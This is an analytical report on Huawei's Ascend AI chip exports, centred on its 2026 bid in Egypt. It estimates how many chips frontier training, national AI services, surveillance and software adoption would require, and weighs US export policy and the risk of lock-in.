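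### How long a frontier training run would take

Training turns these ratios into time:

Time = training operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The operations are all the individual calculations in the run. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. For 1,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation:

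5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁹ seconds, or 40 years

If Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to the same run, it would finish in about ten days.

Grok 4's training run is the largest whose size is known, but newer models have probably used more computing. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One year of such growth from Grok 4 would give a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is the best available estimate for the frontier in late 2026. Growth may have slowed, so the table also includes a run twice the size of Grok 4's. The table shows how many chips would finish each run in 100 days, based on each chip's 16-bit speed.

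| Training operations | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents for 100 days | 910Cs for 100 days | 950DTs for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 40 years | 146,000 | 185,000 | 340,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 80 years | 293,000 | 371,000 | 681,000 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ (trend) | 200 years | 731,000 | 927,000 | 1,700,000 |

Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take 185,000 exported 910Cs in one cluster, about nine times the upper bound on the number of Chinese AI chips sold abroad so far. The training run at the trend estimate would take 927,000, nearly 90 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026.

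The 950DT looks worse than the 910C here because its 16-bit speed is low. A developer who can train in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, would need about 145,000 of the 950DT chips for the Grok 4 run at the announced peak speed, or 180,000 at the lower speed in Huawei's server specifications.

All of these numbers are optimistic for the buyer, because they assume 40 per cent utilisation and leave out breakdowns and restarts. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 per cent utilisation when it estimates the cost of the main stage of training, so 40 per cent is generous even for Nvidia hardware. The Grok 4 run would need 247,000 910Cs at the 30 per cent that Huawei reported for its own Pangu Ultra MoE model, and 495,000 at 15 per cent.

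Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is a more realistic benchmark for Chinese hardware. Its training run took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a thirtieth of Grok 4's, if Cunningham's assumptions about its chips and running time are right and utilisation was 30 per cent. Egypt's 1,408 training chips would need about three years to repeat the run at the same utilisation and in 16-bit precision.

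## What volume would be strategically significant

How many exported chips would be strategically significant depends on what they are used for. A few dozen can run face recognition for a city, while training a frontier model takes at least a hundred thousand in one place.

American regulators have set limits that vary widely by purpose. They measure these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is about 15,800 for an H100 and 8,000 for an Ascend 950.

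| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for Chinese companies at one data centre, 2026 rule | 12 million | about 750 | 1,500 |
| Exempt shipments to one buyer in a year, 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Default allocation for one country, 2025 rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 99,000 |

The H100 figure for the 2026 limit comes from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2025 limits come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department never enforced. The rule's exemption covered amounts that did not present significant national security risks, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The country allocation, described in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), was almost 30 times as large as the exemption.

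Huawei's whole Egyptian bid, at up to 16.1 million TPP, would have fit within the 2025 exemption. But regulators wrote these limits to keep American computing power away from China, so they are a poor guide to what Egypt could do with Chinese chips.

### Training a frontier model

Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 185,000 Ascend 910Cs, and a run on the current trend would take about 927,000. Huawei says clusters of about 100,000 chips are now standard for training some of the largest models, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. The threshold for strategic significance is therefore between 100,000 and a million chips, all in one cluster or in a few closely linked ones.

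Egypt's 1,408 training chips could still train a smaller model, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of data in about four days, assuming 30 per cent utilisation and the 16-bit speed in Huawei's server specifications. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this model would need about 6 × 10²² operations. It would be far from the frontier, but it might be good enough to transcribe Egyptian Arabic or search police files.

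### Running a national AI service

For a service, a volume of chips is best judged by how many people it can serve. Huawei's engineers have published enough measurements for a rough estimate. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the DeepSeek-R1 model on 910Cs. Each chip processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second in the normal configuration. The paper's better-known figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes perfectly balanced work. Each chip assigned to writing answers produced 974 tokens per second with a limit of 30 milliseconds per token.

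The paper doesn't say how long real requests are. Huawei's xDeepServe team gives averages from one production workload in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025): 13,000 tokens of input and 2,100 of output. At the speeds above, one such request takes:

(13,000 ÷ 5,655) + (2,100 ÷ 974) ≈ 4.46 chip-seconds

By this calculation, about 52 per cent of the chips should process prompts and 48 per cent should generate answers. xDeepServe divided its 16 servers equally between the two jobs, which suggests the estimate is realistic.

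The number of daily users is then:

Users = chips × usable share × 86,400 ÷ (peak factor × requests per user × chip-seconds per request)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose that 80 per cent of capacity is usable, that demand at the busiest time is three times the daily average, and that each person makes ten requests a day. For 2,000 chips:

2,000 × 0.8 × 86,400 ÷ (3 × 10 × 4.46) ≈ 1 million users

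These three assumptions are guesses, and the type of use matters even more.

| Use of 2,000 910Cs running DeepSeek-R1 | Requests per user per day | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Short chats, 1,024 tokens in and out | 10 | 8.3 million |
| Long requests, with 90% of the input already stored | 10 | 1.5 million |
| Long requests | 10 | 1.0 million |
| Long requests, with answers at twice the speed or more | 10 | 740,000 |
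| Software agents making long requests all day | 300 | 34,000 |

The estimates for long requests are somewhat optimistic, because Zuo and colleagues measured speed with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, and longer prompts slow the chips down. They also used a CloudMatrix machine with a very fast network, which a buyer of ordinary eight-chip servers wouldn't have. A lighter model on newer chips could run much faster. DeepSeek gets about 6,800 output tokens per second from a 950DT with its V4.1 Flash model, seven times the speed assumed here.

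Egypt has about 120 million people. If a tenth of them used a national assistant every day, the assistant would need about 2,900 chips for short chats or 23,000 for long requests. A service for a million civil servants would need about 2,000 chips for long requests. The threshold for a national service is therefore in the thousands or low tens of thousands of chips, which Huawei could supply. The middle estimate for Malaysia's sovereign cloud, 9,000 910Cs, would serve about 4.7 million people with long requests.

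Huawei's bid would give Egypt a smaller service than that, because only 600 of the 2,008 chips are for inference. At the 910C's speed, those 600 could serve about 310,000 people. If they are 910Bs, which have half the 910C's speed and bandwidth, they could serve 150,000 or fewer.

### Surveillance and military systems

Those 600 chips look much more important if Egypt uses them for surveillance rather than to answer people's questions. 최, who summarised the Bloomberg report for the Korean news agency Newspim, writes that Huawei bid together with iFlytek, a sanctioned Chinese AI company. They offered to recognise vehicles and people using Egypt's population database, and to monitor conditions across cities. Their presentation included the emblem of China's Ministry of Public Security. This is better evidence of iFlytek's involvement than the earlier commentary, because Bloomberg had seen the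 documents.

Searching a national face database takes little hardware. Face-recognition software reduces each face to a list of numbers and looks for the closest match. If each list has 512 numbers of two bytes, the lists for 120 million people take up about 123 gigabytes. Two Ascend 910Bs have 128 gigabytes of memory between them, so three or four would hold the whole database with room to spare.

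Analysing the video takes more. If 10,000 cameras each send five frames a second, and each frame takes 100 billion operations, the analysis needs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 43 of the 910Bs at 30 per cent utilisation. On the same assumptions, 600 chips could handle about 140,000 cameras. The figure for operations per frame is a guess, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the 600 chips could handle 14,000 cameras.

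The threshold for surveillance is therefore tens or hundreds of chips. Forty chips connected to the population register would affect a dissident in Cairo more than a thousand chips used to train a language model. Many military uses, such as translating intercepted messages or sorting drone footage, probably need about as many chips as surveillance does.

But a system like this also needs cameras, software and access to records, and Egypt may lack those rather than the chips. Older or smaller processors could do some of the work. Choosing American hardware would not necessarily prevent such a system either, unless the supplier attached conditions and checked that they were met. The Chinese bid stands out because it combines the chips with recognition software and a plan for using the population database.

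### Spreading Huawei's software

Huawei also wants foreign programmers to learn CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. Whether they do depends on Huawei's share of the accelerators they work with. Suppose a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 go to buyers outside the United States and China, and that Huawei needs to sell those buyers a tenth as many for programmers to take it seriously. It would then have to export about 150,000 chips a year. Matching a tenth of those Nvidia chips' computing power would take 1.1 million Ascend 950s, or three-quarters of Huawei's AI chip output.

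A small country is much easier to influence. If a country has only 10,000 accelerators, adding 2,000 from Huawei would give Huawei a sixth of the total. elDiarioAR reports that Egypt's AI strategy aims for 30,000 AI professionals and more than 250 AI companies by 2030. If the government lent out the 1,408 training chips in eight-chip servers, 176 companies could each have a server.

Access to Chinese chips alone may not persuade programmers to use them, though. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, even with Huawei's engineers nearby and Beijing urging them to switch. An Egyptian start-up has less reason to switch than those laboratories do.

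| Purpose | Chips needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or military analysis | Tens to hundreds | Small recognition models; cameras and records already exist |
| National AI service | 2,000 to 25,000 | From a million civil servants to a tenth of Egypt's population |
| Software foothold in one small country | Low thousands | About 10,000 other accelerators there |
| Software share across the world market | 150,000 to 1 million a year | A tenth of Nvidia's supply outside the US and China |
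| Frontier training | 100,000 to 1 million in one cluster | A run of about 100 days |

Most of these numbers will fall as chips improve. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should have twice the 950's FP8 speed, so a buyer would need about half as many for the same calculations. Frontier training is the exception, because the computation it requires has been growing faster than chip speed.

### Whether small sales lead to large ones

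American officials disagree about how much a first order of a few thousand chips matters. In July 2025 some in the Trump administration wanted to approve American sales to the Gulf quickly, so that Huawei couldn't lock in customers with small shipments and send larger ones later. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 not to take too much comfort from China's low output, given its global ambitions. According to Advisor Perspectives, other officials thought the United States could take its time approving sales because Huawei was offering only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones.

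Events over the following year gave some support to both groups. None of the 2025 offers is known to have led to a sale, so the United States doesn't seem to have lost a customer by waiting. But by August 2026 Huawei was offering Egypt its newest generation of chips instead of the 910B, and Stan argues that a completed sale would prove that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can meet it.

Nvidia went much further in a report it gave the US government in 2025, when it wanted permission to sell advanced chips to China. According to The Wire China, which reviewed the report, Nvidia wrote that Huawei's stockpile and the growing capacity of its manufacturer, SMIC, gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia also warned that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed shut out of China.

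Nvidia expected Huawei to sell a million chips in 2025, not far above the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made. Nvidia's mistake was to treat those chips as equal to its own. It expected SMIC to be making 50,000 910Cs a month by the end of 2026. A year at that rate would provide about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's own production in 2026.

Independent analysts made similar objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even 800,000 910Cs would have had only 5.3 per cent of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. Epoch AI found that Huawei made 6 per cent of the AI chips sold worldwide in early 2026, or about half that after adjusting for performance. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked The Wire China why Huawei had gone to TSMC for millions of chips if it could make that many at home.

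These figures refute the claim about global demand but leave the argument about lock-in open. McGuire notes that the 35,000 GB300s planned for the United Arab Emirates would have half the computing power of the Huawei chips made in China in 2025. This is a good reason to think Huawei can't outcompete Nvidia in the Gulf, but Huawei could still equip an Egyptian ministry, since that order would take half a day's production.

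Exporting American chips in large numbers to keep Huawei out also has risks. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. American hardware in Southeast Asia therefore helped a Chinese laboratory far more than any known export of Ascend chips has helped Huawei. If Chinese companies could use 1 per cent of the 500,000 chips a year once proposed for the UAE, they would have about 14 times the computing power in the Egyptian bid.

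McGuire adds that selling H200s to China itself could give Chinese cloud companies enough chips to build data centres abroad. In December 2025 he found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Supporters of American exports can reply that shortages at home push China to improve its own chips. That may be true, but it concerns China's industry in ten years' time, while the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad helps them now.

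### The comparison with telecoms

Washington wants to prevent China from dominating AI data centres as it did telecommunications, The Business Times reports. The comparison is only partly convincing.

An AI cluster is probably easier to replace than Huawei's phone network equipment, which is spread across thousands of masts and has to work with the new equipment during the change. A cluster sits in one building, and its owner will probably replace it within about five years anyway. Switching can also be easy for its users. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports that Huawei's cloud offers models through industry-standard programming interfaces. An Egyptian company could therefore move its application to a model on Nvidia chips with few changes.

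Optimizations for running models efficiently are harder to move. Much of DeepSeek's work to nearly triple the 950DT's output speed would be useless on other hardware. A surveillance system would be harder still to replace, because the supplier's software connects to cameras, police procedures and the population register. A buyer might keep iFlytek's software for twenty years even if it replaced the chips after five.

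The comparison fails most clearly on supply. Huawei could usually make as many base stations as its customers ordered, but its AI chips are scarce even in China. Suppose Egypt bought 2,000 chips in 2027 and wanted 20,000 more in 2028. If Huawei couldn't deliver them, Egypt would have a good reason to turn to Nvidia, even if its programmers had learned to use Huawei's chips.

Financing has mattered less so far. Chinese state banks lent heavily to foreign buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment, but no such loan is publicly known for the Egyptian or Malaysian projects. At September's prices in China, the chips in the Egyptian bid would cost at most about $75 million, which a government of that size can afford. An order for 100,000 of the 950DTs would cost $3.7 billion for the chips alone, and cheap credit could then decide which supplier wins the contract.

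Lock-in is therefore a serious concern for government systems built around Chinese software, but a weaker one for general computing.

### The American counter-bid in Egypt

The State Department responded to Huawei's bid by trying to assemble a consortium of Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. It also warned that anyone using Huawei's AI chips without American approval could face legal penalties, 최 reports. The warning has force in Egypt because the country also wants American hardware, which needs a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a licensing policy under which American officials presume approval for a group of countries that includes Egypt. Egypt therefore has an easy legal route to Nvidia chips, which it could lose if it defies Washington.

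*Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) describes the contest as a test of whether Washington can compete with Chinese technology diplomacy. Egypt has already benefited from that contest. elDiarioAR reports that Egyptian officials met American developers around the time of Xi Jinping's visit and discussed the size and phases of a possible project. The plan for the Nvidia-based centre followed about a week later, though no public evidence shows that it resulted from the State Department's effort. Still, a bid for 2,008 chips drew the attention of the American government and three of the country's largest technology companies before any chip had left China.

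Other governments may notice, and a minister who wants better terms from Nvidia now has a reason to invite Huawei to bid, even without intending to buy. Offers could then multiply while deliveries stay near zero, which would make the number of offers an even worse guide to exports than it is today.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The American licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which took effect on 19 November, could push some buyers towards Huawei. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. American-owned recipients are exempt only if the exporter files monthly reports. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing have 90 days to obtain a licence, wherever they are located.

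In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says the rule will affect telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects that want to own their chips. He expects new projects to be delayed by months. Huawei has been approaching the kinds of buyers he lists. The National Law Review explains that the controls also continue after the sale, so chips already installed abroad may need a new American authorisation if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers. This might make Huawei more attractive to a government that values control over its own data centre.

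Most buyers, however, can more easily rent from American cloud companies, which are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the rule to favour those companies. One thinks cloud providers may buy from several chip suppliers in future, but the added supplier could as easily be AMD as Huawei. Switching to Ascend chips also wouldn't free a buyer from American legal risk, because those chips carry their own.

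The rule may even leave Huawei with fewer chips to export. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* argues that it will strengthen Huawei by forcing Chinese companies to use domestic hardware. ChinaTalk estimated that those companies use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres. Replacing a tenth of that with Ascend 950s would take some 200,000 chips, or 14 per cent of Huawei's 2026 production. This domestic demand would increase Huawei's sales but make foreign buyers wait longer.

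As of 5 December, no foreign purchase of Ascend chips is known to have followed the rule. The reported effects were on Chinese developers. Moonshot's lease was cancelled, and Zhipu may have to delay its next model. Malaysia, the most likely buyer, accepted American support for its sovereign cloud the day before the rule took effect. A week later, its second finance minister said that the country would comply and was negotiating with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Sixteen days is far too short for a government to change suppliers, so the lack of purchases is weak evidence about 2027.

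Malaysia has left one route open for Huawei's Ascend chips. The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government would enforce the American conditions but would not block Chinese data-centre projects. If those projects can no longer get Nvidia chips, their owners could bring in Ascends from China without any Malaysian buyer choosing Huawei.

### Signs of a real change

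A repeat order would be the best evidence that Huawei is winning customers. A first purchase can be an experiment or a political gesture, but a government that buys 2,000 chips and then orders 5,000 more has probably found them useful and decided it can tolerate the American response.

Deliveries of complete supernodes would show that Huawei is willing to send scarce hardware abroad. A foreign site with 1,024 of the newer chips connected in an Atlas 950 would be stronger evidence of this than one with the same number of old 910Bs. A Chinese state bank loan for billions of dollars' worth of Ascend hardware would suggest that both sides expect large and continuing deliveries, since a trial order would hardly need such financing.

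Brazil is worth watching because Huawei's interest in Latin America came before the new rule. In June, the company was still only considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Brazilian buyers now face the same licence requirement as Malaysian ones, so a formal offer from Huawei in the next few months would be some evidence that the rule has created an opening.

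Malaysia may provide the first useful official numbers. The Business Times reports that the government is drafting a law to make data-centre operators disclose their locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. These disclosures could reveal Ascend deliveries that neither Huawei nor the buyer has announced. But if the law covers only GPUs, operators might leave out Ascends, which Huawei calls NPUs.
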